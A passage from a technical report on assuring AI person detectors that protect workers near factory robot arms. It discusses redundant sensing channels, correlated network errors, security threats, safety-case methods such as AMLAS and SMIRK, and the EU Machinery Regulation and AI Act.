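The same thing happens if the network is allowed to switch off the scanner whenever it recognises a vehicle. If it misclassifies a worker as a vehicle, the worker has no protection. Both arrangements belong at level A1, even if the drawings show a conventional scanner as the last barrier.

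Kurzidem and colleagues added a motion detector based on classical image processing as a fallback. Their cameras record depth as well as colour, which makes the motion detection more stable. The detector can detect a walking worker in a fire suit without having to recognise the worker as a person.

However, the robot arm cannot stop for every movement, because vehicles and the arm itself also move. If the system ignored movement that belongs to a recognised vehicle, both channels would miss a worker whom the network labels as a vehicle. The system also has to ignore the arm's own movement, so it may overlook a worker's hand right beside the arm. Testers should try slow movements close to the arm as well as the crouching worker who keeps still.

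**More cameras or other sensors.** Three cameras around the arm help when a box hides a worker from one of them. They help less when the worker wears something unfamiliar to the detector, such as a fire suit, because it looks unfamiliar from every side. A radar or ultrasonic sensor responds to reflected waves instead of appearance, so the suit's colour and a dark hall don't affect it. But it has other weaknesses. For example, it can miss materials that reflect little of the signal.

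Conventional engineering gives credit for a second channel. Pepperl+Fuchs, a sensor maker, states that its radar and ultrasonic sensors can be used with a fail-safe controller up to Performance Level c, or up to level d in a two-channel design. This credit makes sense for hardware that fails at random, but two copies of the same network give the same answer to the same image, so the second cannot correct a miss by the first.

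### Limits on what the AI may do

If an AI controls the arm, designers can limit its commands instead of adding a second detector. TR 5469 describes both a conventional back-up channel and a supervisor that allows only movements within a safe range, but it warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI no longer contributes anything. For example, an arm too slow to hurt anyone would be safe without a person detector, but the factory wanted the detector so that the arm could move faster.

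Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a project with Hitachi from August 2024 to March 2025. A simulated robot arm learned by trial and error to carry a workpiece to a target without hitting a worker who entered the shared area in different ways. The team surrounded the learned controller with an "AI safety envelope" of measures that protect, monitor and check it, following the architecture in TR 5469.

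In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each measure increased the share that ended safely, and combining them all increased it more than any single measure did. The envelope sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished the task safely by itself, but the team judged the loss of productivity acceptable.

The experiment supports combining several measures against unsafe movements. It is weaker evidence that this protects people the detector misses, because an envelope can keep the arm away from a worker only if it receives the worker's position. If that position comes from the same person detector, the envelope can't keep the arm away from anyone the detector misses.

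### When both channels miss the same person

Suppose two channels each miss 1 in 100 encounters, and the arm stops if either one detects the worker. If their misses are independent, both miss the worker in 1 of 10,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as a dark corner that defeats both. If p is the miss rate of each channel and β the share of its misses with a common cause, then:

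*P(both miss) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²*

The common cause contributes 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 misses in 10,000 encounters. The remaining misses coincide by chance in about 0.9 of 10,000 encounters. Together the two channels miss about 6 in 10,000 encounters, six times as many as they would if they were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Encounters missed by both channels, per million |
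|---|---|
| 0% | 100 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 5% | 590 |
| 20% | 2,064 |
| 60% | 6,016 |

A third channel barely helps if it also fails in the dark corner. At a common-cause share of 5%, adding it reduces the figure only from 590 to about 501 per million. A lamp that removes the common cause would reduce the figure to about 90 per million with only two channels.

Common causes of failure also undermine test plans that, like the one for driverless trains, need only a modest test of each channel. Two independent channels that each miss 1 in 2,000 encounters would together meet the example limit of 1 in 4 million. Testing each channel on about 7,400 encounters without a miss would confirm both rates with a joint confidence of 95%. But if 5% of the misses have a common cause, which separate tests of the channels would not reveal, the pair misses about 1 in 40,000 encounters, a hundred times the limit.

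Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated ...*, examined whether testers could prove independence instead. They describe the overlap by a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always coincide, and get nearly the same formula:

*P(both miss) ≈ ρ × p + p²*

Redundancy gives its full benefit only if the correlation ρ is about as small as p. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it is this small takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly. For a limit of 1 in 4 million, that means more than 10 million encounters.

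### How much do the errors of different networks overlap?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation between the errors of paired small networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs, and found values between 0.57 and 0.74. If two person detectors that each miss 1 in 100 encounters had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss the same 60 or so in 10,000 encounters, which is not much better than the 100 that one detector would miss alone.

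Training the networks on separate images reduced the correlation between their errors from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs. Adding a layer to one network or using different starting values made almost no difference. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but only by making the individual networks worse. Showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions helped more, though the errors were still far from independent.

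The networks' errors overlapped most on images where the networks were most confident. The correlation between their errors was 0.99 or higher in the most confident eighth of images, compared with about 0.23 to 0.45 in the least confident eighth. These figures suggest that a second network is least useful when the first is wrong but confident, although they rest on few cases because confident errors are rare.

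These networks and tasks were simple. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested modern detectors on images from a driving simulator. They counted how many objects at least one detector handled correctly, treating false detections as errors too. A single detector with one camera handled 80.6% correctly. Five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart raised this to 90.3%, while five different networks on the central camera instead raised it to 95.6%. Cameras on opposite sides of a robot arm would probably complement each other better than five in a row on a car.

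The type of network mattered. For each pair, Nagao and Machida give the share of cases that both networks got right and the share that at least one got right. These figures are enough to calculate how many errors the two would have had in common if their errors were independent.

| Pair of networks | Errors in common | At most, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n (same family) | 14.5% | 3.6% |
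| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% |

Even the best pair shared nearly twice as many errors as independent networks would. The two versions of YOLO, a popular family of detectors, shared about four times as many. Adding a newer version of the same network therefore helps much less than adding a different design. Gottschalk and colleagues found almost no benefit from a different design, but their two designs differed by only one layer.

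Overlapping errors are also common in ordinary software. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this a robust result, repeated in experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others. It adds that the value of diversity also depends on whether the failures are identical. Comparing two programs exposes a problem if they calculate different wrong numbers, but not if two person detectors miss the same worker and both report an empty hall.

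More networks also mean more disagreement. In Nagao and Machida's test, there were only 62.8% of objects that all five networks got right. If the arm stops whenever any network reports a person, the false alarms of all five add up. Requiring two of three networks to agree would reduce false alarms but miss many more people. With independent miss rates of 1 in 100, three networks would miss about 300 encounters per million under this rule, compared with one per million if a single detection is enough.

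### When safety and security conflict

Stopping the arm when in doubt protects workers, but it gives an attacker an easy way to halt production. Someone who dazzles a camera every few minutes can keep the arm idle without ever causing the detector to miss a person. It is better to keep the stop and make interference harder, for instance with a second camera angle and a record of who was in the hall. Making the detector less sensitive would prevent these stops but endanger the workers.

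A security patch may fix a vulnerability that lets an intruder change the detector's settings, but it also changes the software that the testers approved. Even a new image-decoding library could alter the pixel values slightly. TR 5469 describes updates as a significant undertaking and recommends that developers plan for them from the earliest stages of design.

Designers can make this conflict less frequent by placing a separate gateway between the detector and the factory's computer network. Technicians can then patch the gateway immediately without changing the detector. If the detector itself needs a patch, the factory can disconnect it from outside networks until the tests are complete.

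Redundancy that protects against accidental misses may not protect against an attacker. A pattern that deceives one network often deceives others, and TR 5469 warns that combining networks does not always protect a system against such patterns. Two networks may share only 5% of their misses on ordinary workers and still both miss someone wearing a jacket with a deceptive print. The print does not change an ultrasonic echo, so a different type of sensor is a much stronger defence against this attack than another network.

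TR 5469 also suggests considering who could attack the system and who could be harmed. If attackers could harm only themselves, designers may in some cases leave out protection against the attack. This hardly ever applies to the factory cell, because a worker who tapes over a camera to avoid false stops also endangers colleagues.

### One analysis for accidents and attacks

Safety engineers look for faults and errors, while security engineers look for people who might interfere. In a joint analysis, the two groups start from the same hazardous event and list its accidental and deliberate causes together.

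Suppose the three cameras send their images over the factory's general computer network, and the hazardous event is that a worker reaches the arm while it is still moving. The safety engineer notes that a large data backup could slow the connection. The security engineer notes that an intruder could flood it on purpose, which looks like a threat to production. Together they realise that late images are dangerous. If the images arrive half a second late, the detector still recognises every worker, so a count of missed detections would not reveal the delay. By then, however, each worker has walked another 800 millimetres, more than a third of the separation distance.

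The team therefore adds a signed timestamp to each image and has the controller stop the arm if the newest image is more than 0.1 seconds old. The permitted delay adds 160 millimetres to the separation distance. These changes protect the worker from late images, but an intruder can still halt production by flooding the connection. To prevent that, the team gives the cameras their own cables, separate from the office network, and locks the cabinet where someone could plug in a laptop. Testers then flood the camera connection while a dummy approaches the arm, and check that the arm stops in time.

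Nobody has to estimate how often an intruder will try this, because the arm stops whether the delay is accidental or deliberate.

IEC TS 63074, a 2023 technical specification, helps machine builders with this work. It applies the relevant parts of IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, to controls that perform safety functions. It covers the effects of attacks on both safety and availability. Its countermeasures include restricting data flows and keeping resources available, which address the two problems in the camera example. It also covers remote access and portable devices, and lists events that should trigger a new security assessment. The European standards body CENELEC published it unchanged in February 2024.

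The specification excludes physical bypassing and deliberate changes to hardware, such as rewiring, and refers to other machinery standards for foreseeable misuse of this kind. It also excludes security requirements for the design of individual devices. A team that relied on it alone could protect the camera's data connection but overlook the possibility that someone might cover the lens with tape.

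### Should AI be the last barrier?

Makers of conventional safety sensors want to keep AI out of the final safeguard. In July 2026, the Norwegian company Sonair introduced ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor for robots. According to All About Industries, the company describes it as a layer that sits beneath any camera or AI system and independently checks whether the space around a robot is safe. The sensor covers a field of 180 by 180 degrees and detects obstacles at various heights, unlike scanners that monitor a single plane, according to Wiley Industry News' *Adar One 3D Ultrasonic Sensor Expands Safety Concepts in Robotics* (2026).

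exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) confirms that the sensor is suitable for Performance Level d. Its dangerous failure rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one failure in 760 years of operation. This figure covers faults in the device. The sensor can also fail to detect something it was never designed to detect, so users still need to check its stated detection capability.

There is a strong case for such a sensor because assessors can examine it with established standards, and developers can retrain the network above it without putting workers at risk. The network's misses then lead to some lost production time at most.

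The opposing argument is that a conventional barrier cannot do the job the factory wanted AI to do. The safety function on exida's certificate is to detect "persons, body parts or hazardous objects" above a certain size. A transport vehicle in the protected zone would therefore stop the arm just as a worker would. If vehicles pass 30 times an hour and each stop lasts ten seconds, the arm stands still for five minutes of every hour. Kurzidem and colleagues consider such restrictions excessive, but also write that technical and legal obstacles still prevent the use of AI in safety-critical settings.

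Some factories can avoid the choice. If vehicles only approach the arm from one side, conventional sensors can guard the other sides. Vehicles could also report their positions over a safety-rated connection, so that the controller ignores an object only if it is where a vehicle has reported itself to be. That would distinguish vehicles from people without AI, although the system might still miss a worker walking close beside a vehicle.

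Where workers and vehicles must share the space next to the arm, the network may have to be part of the last barrier. Even then, a conventional sensor should guard the area closest to the arm, where no vehicle needs to go. For the rest of the space, the network needs the full evidence for level A1, and testers must count the encounters in which all channels miss the same worker.

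## How are the test results combined into a case for safety?

Testing a person detector produces separate results, such as an overall miss rate, a higher one for crouching workers and the outcomes of several attack trials. Somebody then has to decide whether the robot arm may run with people around it. Engineers set out the reasons for that decision in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of the term: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

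### Why one score is not enough

A network's test score can be a poor guide to its performance under other conditions. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a network meant to recognise stop signs in all weather. It missed 3.33% of the signs in a standard collection of photographs, but 32.6% when they added artificial snow to the images.

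A second score for how well the test covers the operating conditions may not reveal the problem either. Sahu and Carlan also tested a network that marks railway tracks in images. They had a list of labels for what the images showed, and their test images contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs (99.7%), but the list did not include fog. Artificial fog reduced the network's score, which measures how closely the marked areas match the real ones, from 57.7% to 43.9%.

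Gaps like this are easier to find in a safety case because its authors have to write down what each result is meant to prove. Suppose they claim that the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 crouching workers. Their evidence is 3,000 staged encounters without a miss, and the rule of three connects the evidence to the claim. They also have to state their assumption that the volunteers crouched the way maintenance workers do. If a mechanic then points out that people usually lie on their backs under the arm, everyone can see which claim is no longer supported.

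Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top, with the smaller claims that together should establish it below. Each branch ends in evidence, with assumptions noted at the side. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, likewise requires both evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, as the National Academies explain.

### The life cycle in ISO/PAS 8800

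Developers of a person detector learn what to specify while they build it, so they have to develop the safety argument at the same time. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes a life cycle for doing this, which Kurzidem and colleagues applied to their factory cell.

| Activity | In the factory cell |
|---|---|
| Set safety requirements | A sufficiently low miss rate within the operational design domain (ODD) |
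| Specify and collect data | Images from three ceiling cameras, including deliberately difficult scenes |
| Choose and design the network | Publicly available detection networks, with a conventional motion detector as a fallback |
| Evaluate performance | About a quarter of the people missed, and the causes sorted into groups |
| Mitigate weaknesses | More camera angles for hidden workers, motion detection for unusual poses |

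Developers repeat these activities until they have enough evidence for an assurance argument, the part of the safety case that covers the AI. They then assess how much confidence the argument deserves. After release, they add what they learn from operation and keep reassessing the remaining doubts.

The argument for the factory cell is unfinished because Kurzidem and colleagues still have to implement the remedies and evaluate them in another round.

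A cycle that ends when there is "enough evidence" has no obvious stopping point. A team that is short of money may decide after a few rounds that the evidence is sufficient, or relax a requirement the network keeps failing. The safety case should therefore record every round, including each changed requirement and the reason for the change.

### The six stages of AMLAS

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to work out much of the argument themselves. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a template for each part of it. Hawkins and colleagues divide the work into six stages, here applied to the factory cell:

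| Stage | What the developers have to justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which system requirements the AI component must meet | The detector must report workers in time, while the switches have their own requirements |
| 2. Requirements | How these translate into measurable properties | A maximum miss rate per encounter and a deadline |
| 3. Data | That the images suit the requirements | Enough crouching workers and fire suits |
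| 4. Learning | That the trained network passes the developers' own tests | Miss rates for each version |
| 5. Verification | That it also passes on data that had no influence on training | The final test |
| 6. Deployment | That it still works in the complete system | Trials with cameras, controls and arm |

The stages involve 34 documents and other items, including the data and the network. If the network fails in stage 5, the developers may have to go back to the data or even reconsider the requirements.

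In an AMLAS example of stage 2, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct position. One resulting requirement for the network is that the box it draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box containing the whole pedestrian. Testers can measure that easily, but it is harder to explain why 10% is close enough for the car to respond correctly.

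AMLAS covers only the AI component. The system's safety requirements are assumed to be correct, and the safety case for the whole machine must show that they are. If a factory fits a faster arm and nobody updates the separation distance, even a flawless AMLAS argument would show only that the detector meets an outdated requirement.

### SMIRK, a complete published example

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes an emergency braking system that stops a simulated car for pedestrians. The team released the software, the data and a complete AMLAS safety case for the system's AI component.

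SMIRK's radar first looks for objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. An out-of-distribution guard then checks whether the detected object resembles the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar objects well, so a poor copy suggests the object is unfamiliar. The car brakes only if the first network detects a pedestrian and the guard accepts it.

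The team added the guard after considering two hazards, both of which could be fatal. If the system fails to detect a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but if it brakes for no reason, the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. The team therefore wanted the system to ignore anything that did not resemble a pedestrian from the training data.

The team kept the operating domain as small as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is always upright.

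The team placed eight simulated people in 616 scenes each, varying their speed, direction and distance. It also simulated 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. Three of the people appeared only in the training data and two only in the developers' own tests. The remaining three, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, appeared only in the final test, so that test showed how the system handled people who had not been used in its development. Engineers from a partner company who had not helped develop the network ran the final test.

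These are the main results from the final test:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections, share of images within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses, share of images within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections, share of images within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirements, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

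Borg and colleagues report that the system with the guard meets every requirement, but the limit in the last row changed between the requirements and the results. Neither version of the system meets all the original requirements. The guarded system fails to meet the original limit of 1%. The network alone would meet that limit, but it makes about twice as many false detections as permitted.

The guard also rejected real people, which raised the number of images with misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The results for each group show that about 92% of the additional misses were of the construction worker, whose miss rate rose from 0.08% to 3.8%. The guard probably rejected him because of his work clothes, since the people in the training data wore casual or business clothes. The overall miss rate stayed below the 7% limit, so anyone who read only the main results would not have seen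 the problem.

SMIRK also continues to ignore an object once the guard has rejected it, even if the rejection was wrong. That may be defensible in a car whose driver is watching the road. In the factory cell, the safe response is to stop, but the same guard could leave the arm moving towards a worker in unfamiliar overalls, with nobody standing by to take over.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and repeated them with small random changes. The car started to brake every time, but in the original 25 it still hit the pedestrian twice because there was too little distance left. In one collision, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second even though the network had detected the person. Even if all 50 runs had been independent, random encounters, they would show only that braking fails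 to start in fewer than about 6% of encounters.

The argument also has a gap in how the 93% target was set. The team took the figure from an example in AMLAS and then checked in the simulator that it was workable. The case can therefore show that the network reaches 93%, but it does not derive that figure from an acceptable number of injuries.

Borg and colleagues also warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically examined how the safety case would carry over to one. They left out deliberate attacks. A simulated road contains only what the programmers put there, so the network saw few things it could mistake for a person. The guard was unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. The network missed 16% of pedestrians at the edge of the image, and the guard raised that to 22%.

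They nevertheless conclude that they have shown how to provide sufficient evidence that the component is safe within its domain. Even an empty road with one pedestrian required a long safety argument, so a factory hall with vehicles, racks and changing work clothes will need a much longer one.

### Documenting an AI safety function for a machine

Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, two students, tried something similar for machinery. Their face recognition system opens a gate to a dangerous machine for authorised workers and switches the machine to a low-energy mode. Its best versions reached about 97% accuracy. To document the system under existing standards, the students had to combine three of them.

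| Document | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis, with a required Performance Level for each hazard | ISO 12100 and ISO 13849-1 |
| List and specification of the safety functions | ISO 13849-1 |
| Requirements for the images | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Definitions of accuracy and related measures | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Assurance argument | ISO/PAS 8800 |

The machinery standards worked well for the parts of the job that do not depend on machine learning. The students used them to work from the danger of the rotating machine to a gate that stays locked when the system fails. But the standards contain little guidance on assessing a function learned from training data, so the students had to use the automotive specification to decide what makes a set of images suitable and how to argue that the network is reliable enough.

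The students' assurance argument has one main claim, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. Supporting claims cover the fail-safe controls, the network's reliability, the data quality, the testing and the remaining risks. The students also list five assumptions, including that the camera and computer keep working and that nobody tries to manipulate the system.

The evidence does not support several steps in this argument. The reliability claim limits wrongful admissions to 1%, but the evidence for it is the overall accuracy and the small variation between repeated runs, neither of which measures wrongful admissions. To show that the data are independent, the students require that no image appears in more than one set. The data could pass this check and still have the weakness listed in the students' table, which is that all the images come from the same environment.

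One assumption in the argument is that a single camera, a controlled environment and a small number of people are adequate for the intended use. The evidence should have established this, but the students write elsewhere in the thesis that the images do not represent the variety of real strangers.

The numbers are also inconsistent. The students expect about ten uses a year, so they equate a 1% error rate with at most one wrongful admission in ten years. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, nearly four times the upper limit of level c, which they assign to this function. The true rate also depends on how often unauthorised people try to enter, which nobody has measured.

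Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson present their system as a conceptual demonstration, not a product ready for approval. Their documentation is still useful, since a reader can find these gaps only because the students put their claims, assumptions and evidence next to each other.

### A safety case for the factory cell

A case for the factory cell needs several claims, because each kind of test answers a different question.

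| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one encounter in 4 million | Encounters without a miss, combined with earlier evidence | The test encounters resemble those in the hall |
| It finds every known group of workers often enough | Staged encounters with different clothing, postures and lighting | The list of groups is complete |
| The system stops the arm when the detector is unsure | Joint tests of detector and monitor | Future misses resemble those in the tests |
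| An attacker with stated means cannot hide a worker | Attack trials with printed clothing and manipulated cameras | Real attackers have no better methods |
| The arm stops before it reaches the worker | Measurements of the whole chain | The brakes and controls still work as they did in the test |

Strong evidence for one safety claim cannot make up for missing evidence for another. If a person detector missed no one in ten million ordinary encounters, that would strongly support the claim that it is reliable in ordinary conditions, but it would show almost nothing about whether it can detect a worker wearing a jacket designed to fool it.

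The Fraunhofer calculation with nine frames met the limit only by assuming that consecutive frames fail independently. The pictures of a person tying a shoe contradict that assumption. Without it, the argument for the low miss rate fails, and better attack trials or faster brakes would not fix it.

One assumption can also support several claims. Suppose the factory buys overalls with reflective strips. This weakens three of the five claims, because the encounters in the test no longer resemble those in the hall, the list of groups lacks one entry, and the monitor has never processed a miss involving these overalls. A safety case should therefore list every assumption with the claims that depend on it, and name a person who checks whether it still holds.

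### Looking only for good news

Critics of safety cases object that the people who write them usually want their product approved, so they start from the conclusion that it is safe and collect evidence that fits. The changed limit in the SMIRK case, whatever the reason for it, shows how easily a failure can become a pass even when nothing is hidden.

One remedy is to make the writers of a safety case look for evidence against their own claims. AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour. The SMIRK log covers partly visible pedestrians, distant children and the guard's problems at close range, but it omits the construction worker, so a log alone does not guarantee that the writers notice the most worrying result. Sahu and Carlan take a more demanding approach and treat new test data as good if the measured performance drops, because the data has then exposed a weakness. An assessor could likewise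 require the case to open with the detector's worst results and explain why each is acceptable.

Review also helps if the reviewers are independent. SMIRK had separate testers and two formal inspections, but the testers and inspectors all came from organisations in the project. The industrial partners were also so worried about liability that Borg and colleagues largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what, which they accept weakens their work. An assessor would need that record to judge whether the people who tested the network had a stake in its success. However, the team published enough detail for outsiders to find the changed limit and the problem with the construction worker, and most companies don't publish that much.

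### How confident is "acceptably safe"?

A second objection is that a safety case usually ends with the words "acceptably safe" and no indication of how sure the authors are. A simple calculation shows why this matters. If the main claim is true only when all the supporting claims are true, then:

*1 − sum of the doubts ≤ confidence in the main claim ≤ confidence in the weakest supporting claim*

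If a safety case depends on five claims, each held with 95% confidence, the doubts add up to 25%, so confidence in the whole case lies between 75% and 95%. To guarantee 95% overall, the assessor would need 99% confidence in each claim. If confidence in one claim is only 50%, confidence in the whole case cannot exceed 50%.

Reviewers can even put a rough number on the faults they have not found. Borg and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, to estimate how much work remained after their inspections. In its simplest form, two people review a document separately:

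*estimated number of problems = problems found by the first × problems found by the second ÷ problems found by both*

If one reviewer finds 20 problems, the other finds 15, and 10 of these are the same, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kind of problem, just as two similar networks may miss the same worker.

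Such confidence figures are useful for comparing the branches of an argument. An assessor who feels 99% sure of the brakes and 60% sure of the list of clothing knows that the next month of testing should go to the clothing. Sceptics object that the figures only make opinions look precise, and for some claims they are right. Nobody can calculate a 95% confidence that the list of worker groups is complete, for example. It would be a mistake to print the combined result on a certificate as if somebody had measured it.

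### When the argument only describes the process

Some safety cases rest on the claim that the product must be safe because the developers followed the method and produced all the documents. The evidence for the main claim in the Chalmers argument comes close to this, since it consists mainly of the risk analysis, the safety concept, and the list and specification of safety functions. These documents show that the students planned carefully, but they don't measure how often the gate opens to a stranger. AMLAS carries the same risk, because a team can complete every item and still have a network that misses workers in fire suits.

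Evidence about the development process can support a measured miss rate but cannot replace it. For example, the final SMIRK results are more credible because the developers never used the test data for training. A practical check is to ask, for each piece of evidence, what result would have made the developers withdraw the claim. For 3,000 staged encounters with crouching workers, it would be a certain number of misses. If the developers cannot name any such result for a document, the document may explain how they worked, but it does not test whether the detector finds people.

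## Which standards and laws require these tests, and who carries them out?

The people who write a safety case should not decide alone what it has to prove. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will set the legal requirements for person detectors in factories from January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers to prevent foreseeable injuries and protect safety software against manipulation, and it requires independent assessment of some products that use machine learning. It does not set a maximum miss rate. Standards are supposed to supply such details, but the main series on AI in safety functions was still being prepared in spring 2026.

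### A standard in the making

ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI by its role in a safety function. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements on developers. ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on the same subject. The German standards body DIN lists Part 1 of the specification as requirements and Part 2 as guidance, and began work on German editions of both in February 2025.

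| Part | Content | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements | Registered as an international project in May 2024 |
| 2 | Guidance | German project begun in February 2025 |
| 3 | Examples of application | Committee draft; comment period closed in April 2026 |

The date for Part 1 comes from an early ISO/IEC project entry, so the text has probably advanced since. The ISO/IEC and IEC entries for Part 3 show the same stage. National standards bodies comment on a committee draft, and the text then needs another vote before publication.

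Developers will use the series together with the existing functional safety standards. For the factory cell, they would still determine the Performance Level with ISO 13849-1 and then use TS 22440 for the network. The British standards body BSI describes a scope that matches the three uses of AI in TR 5469, which are inside a safety function, guarded by a conventional safety function, or as a development tool. The scope of Part 3 also includes "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety. That wording suggests an overview, so developers will probably still have to choose their own attack trials.

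A joint working group of AI experts and functional safety experts is writing the series. In October 2025, shortly before the group met in Sydney, Kindermann, the head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote to a mailing list of safety engineers. In his post, *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), he complains of people who "put some data into a system and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wants AI developers to adopt the habits of functional safety, such as managing requirements and versions and proving that the concept works. Engineers who use AI in a safety function today have to explain why they took the risk, but he expects that one day they may instead have to explain why they left out an AI system that would have prevented an accident.

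Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. EU law gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a product complies with a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An international technical specification such as TS 22440 does not create this presumption by itself.

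### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It covers robots and forklifts, but not trains or cars, except for machinery mounted on them. Its definition of a safety component now includes digital components and software. A company that sells only a trained network for a factory's existing cameras could therefore have the legal duties of a safety component manufacturer.

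Annex III sets out the essential health and safety requirements for every product in the regulation's scope. Manufacturers have to assess the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. For a person detector, they have to consider workers who crouch, carry boxes, or tape over a camera because the robot arm keeps stopping.

Section 1.1.9 of the annex, "protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, does not create a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must identify safety-critical software and data and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in that software or its settings. If an intruder raises the detection threshold, the machine should therefore resist the change and at least record it.

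A printed jacket doesn't fit this section well, because it connects to nothing and alters no stored data. Section 1.2.1, on control systems, fits better. It requires controls to withstand intended and unintended external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. Researchers have been publishing deceptive patterns since 2019, so it gets harder every year for a manufacturer to argue that such a print is too unusual to foresee.

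Section 1.2.1 has further rules for machines with self-evolving behaviour. These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time. Safety software that makes decisions must allow data about those decisions to be recorded, and the maker or user must keep it for a year. After an accident, these records could show whether the network missed the worker or reported them too late.

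### Does a frozen network evolve?

Annex I, Part A lists the products that always need an independent assessment, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. Most developers freeze a safety network after training, and it is disputed whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. The regulation defines 38 terms, including "safety function" and "source code", but not "self-evolving behaviour" or "machine learning".

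On the narrow reading, Part A covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold. This fits the ordinary meaning of the words, because a frozen network's behaviour does not evolve. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the Commission's 2021 proposal listed all AI systems that ensure safety functions and the legislators replaced this with the narrower phrase. Annex III also requires makers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which makes little sense for a network that cannot change.

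The wide reading is based on the purpose of the list. The European Union puts a category in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risk. Both of these conditions fit a frozen person detector well. The narrow reading would also leave the category almost empty, since hardly any responsible maker lets a safety network keep learning on the factory floor. Under TR 5469, continued learning is acceptable only where the AI has no influence on safety.

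Updates make it harder to distinguish a frozen detector from one that keeps learning in use. Suppose a maker collects images from all its customers, retrains the detector every three months and sends out the new version. Each version is frozen, but over a year the product in the hall has changed its behaviour four times because of images recorded there.

The regulation's wording better supports the narrow reading, while its purpose better supports the wide one. The Commission can give its view in guidance, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Meanwhile, a maker who arranges an unnecessary independent assessment loses time and money, but one who wrongly skips it has made the more serious mistake of putting an unapproved safety component on the market.

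This dispute matters less for the factory cell, because Part B of the same annex lists protective devices designed to detect people, whether or not they use AI. Their makers may assess them without an outside body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that monitors occupational risks in Europe, notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. A camera detector sold as a separate safety component will therefore probably need an independent assessment on either reading.

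The dispute matters more when a robot manufacturer develops its own detector and builds it into the machine. The Part B entry would not apply, because it covers devices sold separately. If a frozen network is also outside Part A, the manufacturer could assess the robot and its detector without a third party, even though workers would face the same danger as with a detector bought from a supplier.

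### What the AI Act adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life.

Providers must state the accuracy level and the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. This helps buyers only if the metric is sensible, such as the miss rate per encounter for each difficult group instead of mean average precision.

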